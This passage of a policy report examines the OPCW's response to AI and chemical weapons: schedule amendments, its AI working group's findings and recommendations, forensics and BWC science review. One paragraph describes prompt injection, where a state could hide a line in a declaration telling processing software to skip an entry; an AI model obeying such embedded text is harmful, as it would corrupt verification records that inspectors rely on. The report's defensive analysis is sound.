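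The board gave its main scientific answer in 2003, so better science would not have closed that gap. These chemicals have everyday medical uses, so states could not simply put them on Schedule 1. They needed an agreed reading of the treaty, which chemists can't supply. A government had also openly used such a chemical and defended doing so, whereas no government has defended using a Novichok. The theatre siege killed far more people than the poisonings in England, so a shocking event alone does not produce a quick decision.

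### Did the advice move governments?

The Director-General thought the board had mattered in both cases. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), he noted that the proposals to change the schedules and the Secretariat's evaluations of them had cited the board's Novichok report. He later called its advice on sedating chemicals valuable (OPCW, 2022). Directors-General have an interest in showing that their advisers are useful, but anyone can check whether those documents cite the report.

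The order of events in 2018 suggests that the attack prompted the amendment. Guatemala asked about amending the schedules on 4 April, four weeks before the Director-General published his request to the board, and Russia called for a draft change on 18 April. In the preamble to the main decision, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), states recalled the poisonings and the Director-General's evaluation but did not mention the board's report. The board's discussion in 2011 had led to no change. Governments were also slow to act on its advice on less dramatic subjects. In June 2019 they were still discussing its working groups' 2014 and 2015 recommendations on industry inspections.

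The board also did not supply the definitions. The specific chemicals that the Western sponsors gave as examples had not appeared in the open literature on Novichoks, and the claim that one of the families included the Salisbury agent came from diplomats. The sponsors apparently had information that the board could not find in its two-month search.

Scientific advice affected what went on the list. The Secretariat's evaluation led to 14 of Russia's proposed chemicals being left off, and its staff briefed diplomats with drawings of the molecules, which newcomers followed more easily than the long chemical names. The board's finding that the chemicals had no known peaceful use removed a likely objection to listing them. The attack put the schedules on the agenda, and without it governments would probably have left them alone. Once governments had decided to act, the advice helped them finish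 the changes.

### Listing chemicals that software proposes

Ekins's program suggested 40,000 molecules in under six hours, while the OPCW took 27 months to add one set of related agents. Listing chemicals one at a time can't keep up with programs like this. The better method, also used in the 2019 amendment, is to list broad families of chemicals, because one family can cover billions of molecules before anyone designs them.

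In August 2020, within months of the amendment taking effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with a nerve agent that the amended schedules did not cover. The agent combined features of two of the new entries, one of which lists only one chemical. Costanzi and Koblentz, two academic critics, had argued for further additions, but Kelle thought no list would ever be complete.

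Broad families work best for chemicals that nobody sells. A pattern wide enough to catch unknown relatives of a pesticide or a medicine would also catch legitimate products, and the companies that make them would object. A family also covers only variants of molecules that chemists already recognise as dangerous, so it could miss a design with a new kind of structure.

Governments would find it hard to add an AI-designed poison to the treaty's schedules based on a computer's prediction alone. In 2019 a board member presented computed properties of the new nerve agents, and members recommended testing the method on agents with known properties before relying on it for unknown ones. Some other published calculations had already disagreed with what was known about the Salisbury chemical. With a new AI-designed poison, the board would probably have a plausible structure and no measurements, as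 it did with Novichoks in 2011. Collecting those measurements means making the poison, and publishing its structure in a schedule could help people who want to copy it, a fear that delegations raised repeatedly in 2018 and 2019.

The schedules remain useful for inspection. After the amendment, the OPCW added data on the new chemicals to its reference library. In July 2018 the board had recommended collecting such data, and in March 2021 the Council approved the first batch that Kelle cites. Software could also help customs officers, who can't tell from a chemical's name whether it belongs to a family of 300 billion. Researchers have described programs that compare a molecule's structure with the schedules, but Kelle notes that non-chemists still need versions they can use routinely, and that governments have not settled how they would approve them.

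States have to rely on the general purpose criterion for chemicals that are on no list. Kelle urged them to reaffirm it at the 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), the board recommended holding workshops, before the next review conference, on the chemicals added to the schedules in 2019, on sedating chemicals, and on the science behind further changes to the schedules, including the quantities that states must declare.

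## The OPCW's working group on artificial intelligence

The Scientific Advisory Board's April 2025 session began with AI. The Director-General told the board that AI remained a priority but encouraged it to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). A temporary working group had by then been studying AI for three months, and in March 2026 it published a 120-page report with 16 recommendations.

### Seven years and ten months

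The board's first recommendation on AI, dated 30 April 2018, set no deadline and didn't call for a dedicated study. The board carried it out four years later by holding the workshop where Ekins spoke. In 2023 the board advised monitoring the field closely, again without a deadline.

The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. On 22 and 23 April the Director-General brought ten outside experts, two of them board members, to the OPCW to discuss what AI could do and where it was heading. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to AiXist (2025), a non-governmental consortium concerned with existential risks from AI. In June the Director-General gave the keynote speech at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Early in July the Secretariat launched a research competition, through which it later selected four projects on identifying chemicals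 and on chemical forensics. On 9 July the Director-General announced the working group, following a recommendation from the board.

CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of treaty documents, dates the group's report to 3 March 2026, seven years and ten months after the board's first recommendation. About four-fifths of that time passed before the Director-General announced the group. The group published its report 14 months after its first day. The OPCW announced a study 19 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and published one 39 months after the release.

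The OPCW could have had some advice much sooner. The April 2024 meeting took ten people two days, and the Director-General, who convened it himself, could have held a similar one in any of the previous six years.

### The Rabat conference

Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024, after the working group was announced but before it started. The 190 participants came from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. They represented all five of the OPCW's regional groups but fewer than a quarter of its members (46 States Parties).

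The Director-General announced the working group three months before the Rabat conference, so the conference can't have prompted it, although the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes the group as building on the momentum of Rabat and earlier events. Rabat's influence is easier to see in the OPCW's later attention to countries with little AI of their own. The conference stressed that all regions should benefit from AI and that AI could help developing countries carry out the CWC. In June 2025 the Secretariat and China ran a four-day workshop in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 States Parties, who called for wider access to AI. The Secretariat plans to hold an AI training programme every year.

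For many governments, the discussion of AI at the OPCW is partly about who gets to use it. The working group's last two recommendations cover training for States Parties and a scheme that would pair countries that have advanced AI capabilities with those starting out.

### Who was in the group

Three of the group's 15 members also sat on the Scientific Advisory Board. Eight members worked at universities, three at companies and two at military institutions. One worked at CAS, the American Chemical Society's chemical information division, and one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture, a consulting firm, chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair. According to the OPCW, the members came from 14 States Parties, but their employers were in only 12 countries. None worked in India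 or Russia.

Some members had a commercial interest in the subject. One worked for Chemical.AI, which sells software that plans how to make molecules. CAS launched a similar product in 2023 with molecule.one, a Polish company, and speakers from CAS and molecule.one addressed the group. People who build these tools know their weaknesses better than outsiders do. The group later recommended persuading vendors to control access to their tools, which is gentler than regulating them. The commercial ties may not have affected that choice, because the OPCW has no power to regulate vendors.

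Google DeepMind was the only leading developer of general-purpose AI models with an employee in the group, Michael Kuiper, who led the work on synthesis and automation. His colleague Joana Iljazi spoke at the first meeting about the newest models and the company's safety work, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). Her team studies how someone might misuse a model, tests the model against limits set in advance, and then adds safeguards. In the discussion, she and others acknowledged that people could still get around some safeguards. Members also discussed whether current tests were good enough to detect new threats.

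The group's members and invited speakers include nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The group did use the institutes' published work, including draft American guidance on preventing misuse of AI models. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records that one subgroup suggested aligning the OPCW's efforts with those of the institutes. Inviting an institute would have been easy, as the group heard from the IAEA that same week. The group might have learned how the institutes test models for chemical risks, and perhaps something about results they don't publish.

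### How it worked

The group met in person three times in 2025, in the Netherlands in April and September and in Shanghai in June. Each meeting lasted three days. From March to November it also met online every two weeks. It heard 26 presentations, 13 by invited experts, ten by its own members and three by Secretariat staff, who explained what inspectors need and what constrains them.

Four subgroups divided up the technical questions. Kuiper's covered planning and automating chemical synthesis, another covered managing data, a third covered predicting chemical properties and combining sensor readings, and the fourth covered simulation and training. Much of this work concerned how the OPCW itself could use AI, and ten of the 16 recommendations deal with its own tools and staff or with training for governments.

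The members built their consensus in stages. At a September meeting, the leader of each subgroup presented draft recommendations, and the group decided to go ahead with them and remove duplicates and contradictions over the following weeks. Only 12 members attended, and the chair was absent. The chair, vice-chair and subgroup leaders merged the texts in December and sent the result to all members for agreement.

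The United States and China, the two leading rivals in AI, both supported the group's work. The United States and the European Union helped to pay for it, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, a bloc of emerging economies.

The group also used AI in its own writing. Members contributed at different times and through different channels, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned their contributions into draft text and kept track of successive versions. They made illustrations with Nano Banana, an image generator, then redrew or restyled them by hand. In an annex, the group wrote that people and AI together had produced better work than either could alone. It described no comparison to support this, though such a benefit is plausible for a part-time group with a short deadline. The group made the final decisions itself and considered expert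 review essential at every stage.

### What it found about planning software

In April, members of Kuiper's subgroup initially agreed that reliable retrosynthesis software existed and that the problem was largely solved. But at the same meeting, Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one estimated that 30% to 50% of chemical reactions fail, which makes a plan with many steps fragile. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and a member of the group, also said there that he thought truly predictive models of chemistry were still decades away.

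By June the subgroup was more cautious. It had looked at publicly available tools and found that they mostly led users to already published routes, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Finding a new route to a complex molecule took more sophisticated software, and an expert still had to judge whether the route would work. Bartosz Grzybowski, who develops such software, told the group that this is difficult partly because chemistry has more than 100,000 types of reaction, and whether one works depends on the molecules involved. Journals mostly publish successful reactions, so software trained on them gets few of the failed examples it needs.

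The subgroup also pointed out that retrosynthesis software works backwards from a known structure, so it cannot be used when nobody knows the structure of a threatening chemical. Programs that invent molecules can suggest relatives of known agents, but they usually produce too many for anyone to rank with confidence, as the 2022 experiment did with its 40,000 candidates. Someone must still make and test a molecule to learn what it does. The subgroup saw this stage as both a limit on AI and a point that authorities could monitor.

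The OPCW group concluded in its final report that planning tools can lower technical barriers and shorten the search for a workable route. The speakers' evidence supports this modest claim. The written evidence is thinner, because the three publications the group cited on the tools' abilities date from 2022 and 2023, before many of the tools in use when the group met.

### What it found about automated laboratories

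The group distinguished two kinds of automated laboratory. Clients of a cloud laboratory may pay by subscription or by experiment, and they decide which experiments to run. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, as in Bourne's reactor. Researchers have also described laboratories that combine the two, in which users operate a self-driving laboratory remotely.

Jason Hein, a member of the group who builds self-driving laboratories at the University of British Columbia, gave an example of how these laboratories can replace skill. A first-year undergraduate completed a complex synthesis on his team's equipment, which gave warnings when, for example, the student added an ingredient too quickly. Because Hein's team had built and set up the equipment, the example does not show what a novice could do alone. Hein expected such systems to suit shared facilities better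 than ordinary laboratories.

In September Kuiper's subgroup judged that the immediate risk of misuse was limited, because cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up meant that work with toxic chemicals still needed substantial human involvement and expertise. The final report puts more weight on future developments. The group expected automated laboratories to become cheaper, more standardised and easier to operate remotely, with software making more of the decisions that chemists make now. It also wrote that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can already coordinate several stages of design and testing. It cited no study for this claim, although agents are among the fastest-changing parts of the field.

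Customers of cloud laboratories leave few records of chemical purchases, so the group thought the providers' digital records might matter more to authorities. If providers keep those records and examine unusual requests, some work could even be easier to check in a cloud laboratory than in an ordinary one.

#### A picture of 2025

The group had one year, and the Director-General asked it to cover the current state of AI and the progress expected soon. The group left out what it called "speculative or long-term" possibilities. This kept the report practical, but the next review conference will not meet until about 2028 and will need newer evidence. The group's terms of reference allowed the board and the Director-General to extend it after the first year. The group concluded that no single study with a fixed end date would be enough.

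The group's method was also better suited to describing tools than to measuring their effects. Members listened to experts and relied heavily on published reviews, which summarise research that was often a year or more old when the review appeared. The group's account of its method includes no trials comparing people who had AI with people who did not. The group therefore could not say how much the tools help someone with a given level of training, which was the question critics of the 2022 warning had focused on.

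### Recommendations 1 to 6

The first six recommendations concern AI outside the OPCW. The other ten are mostly about using AI within it, for example to process declarations.

| Recommendation | What the OPCW would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep monitoring AI | Assess advances and industry trends through staff reviews, expert meetings or focus groups of the board | A person in charge, a timetable and a budget |
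| 2. Monitor automated laboratories | Work with leading developers, assess the technology regularly and run exercises based on real uses | Staff who understand laboratory robotics, and developers who will let them in |
| 3. Strengthen outside relationships | Take part in international work on AI safety and ethics | Staff time |
| 4. List vendors of synthesis planning tools | Keep the list current, warn vendors of the risks and encourage them to control access | Regular market research and willing companies |
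| 5. Build partnerships | Connect AI developers, chemists, arms control experts and journals | Contacts outside chemistry |
| 6. List signs of misuse | Agree on warning signs with experts from States Parties | Companies that share information and authorities that can act on it |

#### Monitoring

Recommendation 1 largely repeats the board's advice from 2018 and 2023. It suggests ways to monitor AI but doesn't say how often or who is responsible, so the Secretariat could comply by holding an occasional expert meeting. At both the April and June meetings, one subgroup proposed a stronger measure, a permanent AI unit under the Scientific Advisory Board. The final 16 recommendations don't include the unit, perhaps because it would have needed funding every year.

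The exercises in Recommendation 2 could produce evidence that the group lacked, for instance by measuring how far an untrained person can get in an automated laboratory using a harmless chemical. The OPCW would first need people who can design such a test, and Recommendation 10 is to hire AI specialists.

#### Companies and journals

The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can inform AI developers and try to persuade them, but only governments can compel them. The group thought the OPCW could also contribute to certification standards for AI tools used in chemistry.

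The group said it would be useful for vendors to check who their users are and why they want access, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test tools for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It wanted the OPCW to pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without such checks. Some of these are open-source programs that people run on their own computers, so the developer can't see what they do with them. Warning the developers might influence future versions but would not affect copies people already have.

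If the vendor list marked the tools with the weakest checks, it would help inspectors and governments, but also anyone who wanted to avoid checks. The group explained that listing a vendor would not mean endorsing it, but the recommendation does not specify who would see the list. The Secretariat could avoid the problem by sharing the list only with governments.

Journals are a promising place to start on Recommendation 5. The editor and reviewers who removed details from the 2022 paper had to decide for themselves what was too sensitive. In 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop on similar decisions about computer modelling in biology, and the OPCW could help chemistry journals do the same. The OPCW has worked with chemists' professional bodies on ethics for two decades, but many AI developers don't belong to those bodies. The working group found that the OPCW's traditional outreach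 no longer reaches everyone it should.

#### Signs of misuse

For Recommendation 6 the group suggested four possible signs:

- someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason
- a synthesis platform receives unusual patterns of queries
- someone hides their identity while making sensitive queries
- someone rapidly develops new precursors or intermediates

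The first sign is old and has little to do with AI. The other three would be hard to interpret because drug companies also keep their work secret and search quickly through unusual molecules, and self-driving laboratories exist to speed up such searches. Any one of these signs would flag many innocent chemists, so authorities would need to combine several with information about the person involved.

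Authorities would also need the legal power to act on the warnings. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the group that almost a third of States Parties had no national legislation to enforce their obligations under the CWC. An official in one of those countries may have no power to ask a company for its records. The group planned for the list to change as the technology does and suggested that national experts develop it in workshops. Those workshops could also reveal which countries cannot act on the warnings.

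### How the OPCW and its members responded

The Director-General presented the report to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026, a week after its publication date. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he called it relevant and up to date and said he hoped governments would use it as a basis for discussion. He added that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it formally, and that he would then have to endorse it. An OPCW press release the next day called the report a landmark.

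Publishing without waiting for the board's approval gave governments the findings sooner. The board had last held a regular session in April 2025 and had scheduled the next for 5 to 8 May 2026, so waiting would have delayed publication by at least two months, not counting the time for the Director-General's usual written reply. The recommendations remained the advice of 15 experts, rather than of the board, until the board and the Director-General had both acted.

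The Council discussed emerging technologies at the same March session. In a statement joined by 13 other countries, the European Union (2026) welcomed the report and called for experts to monitor AI continuously. It wanted all States Parties to take part, along with outside experts and civil society, and offered to keep making voluntary contributions.

India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among States Parties on how to put them into practice, covering cost, the effect on the Secretariat's structure and priorities, data security and human oversight. India also thought proposals to add AI ethics to the OPCW's education work needed wider discussion among governments. It promoted a voluntary framework, from the AI summit it had hosted in February, that aims to make AI tools easier for all countries to adopt.

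The two statements suggest different ways of paying for the work. Voluntary contributions like the EU's, which had already helped pay for the working group, can start a project quickly. They also give donors more influence over what the OPCW does first, which matters to a country worried about the organisation's priorities. The consultations India wanted would give every member a say but take longer.

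In April 2026 Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, presented the findings in a set of slides titled *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The slides described the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical and left political considerations to the Director-General and States Parties. Several of the first six recommendations need few political decisions. The Secretariat could start a vendor list or invite AI developers to a meeting on its own initiative, as the Director-General did in April 2024. Acting on signs of misuse will depend much more on governments, because their officials would have to recognise the signs and investigate.

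## Bringing AI tools into chemical weapons inspection

Recommendations 7 to 16 of the working group's report would mostly bring AI into the OPCW's own work. As far as the public record shows, the Secretariat has tried little of this. It has run a small research competition, which it started before the working group met, and a pilot training project for governments.

### The AI Research Challenge

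The Secretariat opened the competition, the AI Research Challenge, in July 2024 and accepted entries until 16 August. It offered four one-year contracts of up to €65,000 each, or €260,000 in all (OPCW, 2024). The European Union and the United Kingdom funded the contracts, according to a copy of the winners' announcement, *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025). Researchers in any member state could enter by submitting a written proposal. Secretariat staff and members of the Scientific Advisory Board judged the entries, partly on whether the OPCW might realistically use the idea one day.

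The OPCW ruled out proposals about its own business processes. It suggested topics such as searching documents for emerging threats and using open sources to check reports of chemical attacks, but all four winners worked on chemical data instead.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked on mass spectrometry, in which an instrument breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass to produce a spectrum. Two batches of the same nerve agent contain different traces of leftover ingredients and by-products, and Dstl wanted software that could identify these differences so that investigators could compare samples. The reliance on open data in its project notice, *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025), is a likely weakness. Laboratories publish very little about warfare agents, so the software would have few examples of the substances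 that matter most.

The Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research (TNO) ran a project, *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), that was also meant to extract clues about a chemical's origin.

The University of Alberta in Canada proposed *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025). Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, and a chemical language model learns patterns in those strings much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team planned to turn the model's predictions into a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents. The Korea Military Academy's project was *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025). Nerve agents are organophosphorus compounds. Vapour pressure indicates how readily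 a liquid evaporates, and inspectors need it to judge whether they might inhale a poison and what protective gear to wear.

The teams had to deliver final reports by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the OPCW described all four projects as unfinished. In April 2026 a separate working group on chemical forensics recommended sharing the Challenge's tools and databases with laboratories, which suggests that the teams had produced something usable. Neither the OPCW nor the teams seem to have published accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Dstl's software compares samples better than an experienced analyst. A contract of €65,000 pays for roughly one researcher for a year. The Secretariat expected the projects only to show whether AI was technically feasible for its work.

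The OPCW's laboratory has also offered a student thesis on the subject, which CLHC, a forensic science centre in Amsterdam, advertised in its notice *AI and ML in mass spectrometry*.

### One declaration, from scan to database

About 90 States Parties send the OPCW regular declarations. Nearly a third of them don't use the standard formats, and some send printed or handwritten pages. Staff type in the data from non-standard submissions by hand. A declaration can arrive in any of six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Much of the older material exists only on paper or as poor scans, which makes it hard to look for trends.

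Recommendation 7 is to build or buy a system that would do most of the reading. The working group modelled it on tools the IAEA has begun developing for its own reports. The system might read, for example, a ministry's scanned declaration in Spanish, where page 14 records that a local company imported 18 tonnes of a chemical on Schedule 2, the middle of the treaty's three lists.

1. **Text extraction.** The software turns the scan into text and stores the original image with it. On a bad scan it might read 18 as 13. The IAEA's tools give a confidence score that helps staff find doubtful readings.
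2. **Translation.** The software translates the text into English, and someone with professional command of both languages checks the result. Chemical names are the hardest part, because one compound can have several names. A wrong name would credit the 18 tonnes to a different chemical.
3. **Expert correction.** The software copies the chemical, the quantity and the trading partner into separate fields. An expert compares them with the original, edits them and approves the record.
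4. **Storage.** The record goes into a searchable database on a network with no outside connection. A log shows who validated each step and who has opened the file since.
5. **Anomaly check.** The software compares the 18 tonnes with what the exporting country declared and flags any difference.

Under the group's rules, the expert in step 3 may correct the software's reading but never the state's own figures. If the ministry wrote 13 when it meant 18, the database must show 13, and only the ministry can change it. A person also judges what caused a flagged difference, which could be a misread digit, a clerk's typing error, two countries counting shipments differently, or a company diverting chemicals.

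#### What a mistake would cost

If the expert doesn't notice that the software misread 18 as 13, five tonnes will seem to be missing. Staff will lose time on the error, and a government that reported correctly may have to explain the discrepancy. The opposite error is more dangerous, because software that reads a false 13 as 18 could make a dishonest declaration match the exporter's figures, and nobody would question it. Leaks would also be harmful, because declarations contain companies' confidential data and states share them on the understanding that the OPCW will protect them.

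The OPCW group judged that the EU's AI law would classify such a system as high-risk. It wanted the Secretariat to start with a pilot on a small set of declarations, test the software on reference documents, and set an error rate that would trigger a wider review.

The expert review in step 3 is probably the weak point. People who have approved hundreds of correct records tend to stop looking closely, which is a risk with a 2,000-page declaration. The group wanted staff to learn to distrust automated output. The Secretariat could also measure the problem by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the experts catch.

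Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside a document works as an instruction to the model. Declarations come from outside the organisation, so in principle a state could hide a line telling the software to skip an entry. The group recommended filtering what goes into the model and monitoring it continuously.

More than two-thirds of the states that send declarations already use standard formats, and persuading the rest to do so would remove much of the typing without any AI. It would not help with the archive of past declarations, and checks for anomalies work much better when they can draw on a country's whole history. The group noted that other organisations had needed substantial initial investment to prepare data and train staff. There is no public sign yet that the OPCW has begun a pilot.

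### Identifying a chemical that no library holds

When inspectors bring back samples from a suspected attack, the OPCW sends the samples to two laboratories. The laboratories identify a chemical by comparing it with an authentic sample of the same substance or by matching its spectrum to one in a database. Neither method works at first for a new poison that is not in any reference library.

Models that predict spectra can help laboratories identify chemicals that have no reference spectrum. Chemists could draw up thousands of plausible relatives of known agents, have a model predict the spectrum of each, and rank them by how closely they match the measurement. Newer models predict spectra orders of magnitude faster than conventional quantum calculations, so a library of millions of predicted spectra is practical. Other models propose a structure directly from the measured spectrum. Both methods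 produce only a shortlist, so the laboratory would still have to make a small amount of the best candidate and measure it before telling governments what the chemical was.

These models learn from measured examples, and their accuracy depends on how many they have. The OPCW group cited a model that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests for 190,000 chemicals, while repeated animal tests agree only about 81% of the time. Few examples exist for warfare agents because attacks are rare, some laboratories can't publish for security reasons, and many states hesitate to share data on Schedule 1 chemicals, whose impurities might reveal how to make them. As with the toxicity scores of 2022, predictions will be weakest for molecules unlike the training examples, which are the ones the OPCW worries about.

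Recommendation 9 is to evaluate such models and, where necessary, develop them. It also covers combining readings from several detectors, for example on drones. A harmless substance that sets off one detector is unlikely to set off another that measures a different property, so using both should reduce false alarms.

Recommendation 14 is more sensitive. The Secretariat would explore using AI to map chemicals related to known agents and possible ways to make them from ingredients that no treaty controls. This would help the OPCW prepare and might suggest families of chemicals to add to the schedules. The map would also catalogue what Ekins's program produced in 2022, with production routes added. Before work starts, the Secretariat would need to decide who may see the results.

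### The forensics group and its laboratories

After a laboratory identifies a nerve agent, chemical forensics can help it investigate how the agent was made and whether two samples came from the same batch. Impurities, which every chemical contains, provide clues to both questions. At the end of 2019, the OPCW's group on investigative science recommended a dedicated study of chemical forensics, and a new working group spent two years on one. The OPCW published the working group's report, *Chemical Forensics*, in April 2026, a month after the report on AI.

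Forensic scientists give their answers as probabilities. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting in Helsinki where Anders Nordgaard of the Swedish police's forensic centre explained the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If 90% of sample pairs from one batch would match as closely as the two in hand, and only 1% of pairs from different batches would, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so an investigator who started with even odds of a common origin should now put them at 90 to 1.

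The 1% in that calculation has to come from comparing many unrelated batches. If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would fall from 90 to 9. Police laboratories can make this comparison for cocaine because they have many seizures, but hardly anyone has a collection of unrelated batches of sarin. The forensics group therefore wanted a database of spectra, impurities and production routes, with rules for removing details that identify the laboratory supplying the data. It thought AI-generated entries might fill some gaps, provided they were labelled as predictions and someone tried to validate them.

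Many of the group's 19 recommendations fall to the Designated Laboratories, the national laboratories that the OPCW has approved to analyse samples. These laboratories are already accredited to an international standard, and most have the high-resolution mass spectrometers that forensics requires. They also take regular proficiency tests, so the OPCW can introduce a new skill by adding forensic questions to those tests. The AI group's advice has no comparable route into practice, because most of recommendations 7 to 14 fall to a Secretariat that would first have to hire people able to carry them out.

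Existing laboratories won't necessarily take part. The OPCW once added an optional trace sample to its proficiency tests, and few laboratories analysed it. The forensics group suggested offering a realistic scenario, more time and recognition for laboratories that do well. It also noted that the laboratories have competing priorities, and asked the OPCW to help find money for joint research.

### Money, staff and training

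Both groups recommended hiring a data scientist. One person could start on both jobs, since the forensic database and the declarations system need similar skills. The AI group also wanted software engineers, and advanced training for five to ten of the OPCW's existing specialists, who would help define projects and test the results. The group's case for careful data management relies in places on commercial sources. Its estimate of the time saved in preparing data, about 75%, comes from Precisely, which sells data-quality software.

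| Recommendation | Public sign of money or a trial |
|---|---|
| 7. System for processing declarations | The group proposed a pilot; none announced |
| 8. Review of where else AI could help verification | None |
| 9. Models for detecting and identifying chemicals | €260,000 for the four Challenge projects |
| 10. AI specialists on the staff | None specific to the recommendation |
| 11. Virtual-reality training for inspectors | Related plans for first responders and hospitals, if resources allow |
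| 12. Simulated chemical plants and accidents | None |
| 13. Secure chatbot for staff | None at the OPCW; the IAEA has built one |
| 14. Map of chemicals related to known agents | The Alberta project overlaps with it |
| 15. Training programme for States Parties | A pilot project, with yearly workshops planned |
| 16. Pairing of countries with more and less AI capacity | None for AI; a laboratory scheme serves as the model |

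Recommendation 11 describes simulated inspections in which an inspector would practise in a virtual scene while handling a real detector and wearing real protective equipment. The software would introduce unexpected events, and an instructor could step in at any point. Inspectors could rehearse accidents and attacks that would be too dangerous to stage. Simulations are also a sensible place for the OPCW to gain experience with AI, because mistakes in training are less serious than mistakes in a declaration, which can end up in a diplomatic exchange.

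The chatbot in Recommendation 13 would translate and summarise documents, draft emails and look up technical information for inspectors, such as how a device works. It would run on an isolated network, and staff would check its answers before using them.

For Recommendation 16, the group drew on a programme that began in December 2002, in which an experienced laboratory coaches one in a developing country. Those partners can measure progress because the weaker laboratory can try a proficiency test. The OPCW has no equivalent test of a country's ability to use AI, so the Secretariat would have to define a successful partnership. The group accepted that some countries can't afford everything it proposed, and gave priority to basic data management and training in recognising misuse.

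Training for governments has gone furthest, partly because it started before the group reported. Workshops were held in Shanghai in 2025 and in Seoul and Hangzhou in 2026. In September 2025 the Secretariat said it was looking at whether AI could check countries' draft laws against the treaty's requirements. It also asked governments to help fund such work.

The four-day Hangzhou workshop on using AI to manage chemical safety and security opened on 1 September, according to eHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Xie Yuansheng, China's vice minister of industry and information technology, offered to develop more AI tools that other countries could use in prohibiting chemical weapons. If the pairing scheme goes ahead, China would be an obvious candidate to lead some of the partnerships. The Secretariat would also have to decide whose software inspectors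 and licensing officials in poorer countries learn to rely on.

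## Science review under the Biological Weapons Convention and a trial run on AI

The OPCW could set up its AI group because it had a Director-General to ask for one, a standing board to oversee it and staff to run the meetings. The BWC has neither a director nor a standing board, and its only staff are the few officials in its support unit. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded governments that the treaty still lacks a permanent body to assess science and technology, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Governments have relied instead on background papers and short annual meetings, which produced much discussion but very few decisions. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, and the US National Academies simulated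 an advisory body on AI to see how one might work.

### Article XII and the missing organisation

Article XII of the BWC requires review conferences to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". It doesn't specify who should find those developments and judge whether they matter. Officials partly met this need with background papers. For the Fifth Review Conference, which opened on 19 November 2001, they issued an addendum to their science paper on 26 October, so governments had 24 days to read it and consult their own scientists. Nobody had to reply to such a paper, whereas the OPCW's Director-General answers the Scientific Advisory Board in writing.

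Several governments wanted something more permanent. In 1986, six years after Argentina's proposal, the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany suggested a group of scientific experts. Revill and colleagues found that the European Union proposed a scientific advisory panel in 2001 and that twelve Latin American states proposed regular meetings of government experts in 2006. The idea had support on both sides of the Cold War and in richer and poorer countries, so its failure cannot be attributed to a single bloc.

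The BWC might also have acquired an organisation through a protocol that its members began negotiating in the 1990s. This additional agreement would have set up verification and a body to run it, much like the OPCW for chemical weapons. The United States ended the negotiations in 2001. In 2021, many non-aligned states were still calling for the talks to resume and the United States was still arguing against a protocol, according to Lentzos's SIPRI yearbook chapter on that year, *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*.

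The collapse left the BWC without an organisation that could host a scientific board or a director who could ask the board questions. It also made smaller proposals harder to agree on. Three of the 42 governments that answered UNIDIR's survey thought a science review mechanism unimportant or only somewhat important. They said this was because the BWC had no verification and no mechanism for Article X, which covers peaceful cooperation in biology. A government that still wants the protocol may see an advisory body as a poor substitute for it.

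### The annual meetings

From 2012 to 2015, States Parties discussed science every year as a standing agenda item. They allotted ten days a year to all their meetings, five for experts and five for the States Parties. Science shared those days with two other standing items and a fourth topic that changed every two years.

In 2013 delegates reviewed technologies for detecting, diagnosing and treating infectious disease. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2013) records their agreement that some of these advances could also help someone make a pathogen more resistant to drugs or produce it more efficiently. In response they noted "the value of" promoting oversight, sharing information and talking to scientists. They agreed only on the value of considering, in future meetings, ways to make the review process more systematic. They attached a digest of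 more specific proposals to the report and recorded that it "was not agreed upon and consequently has no status".

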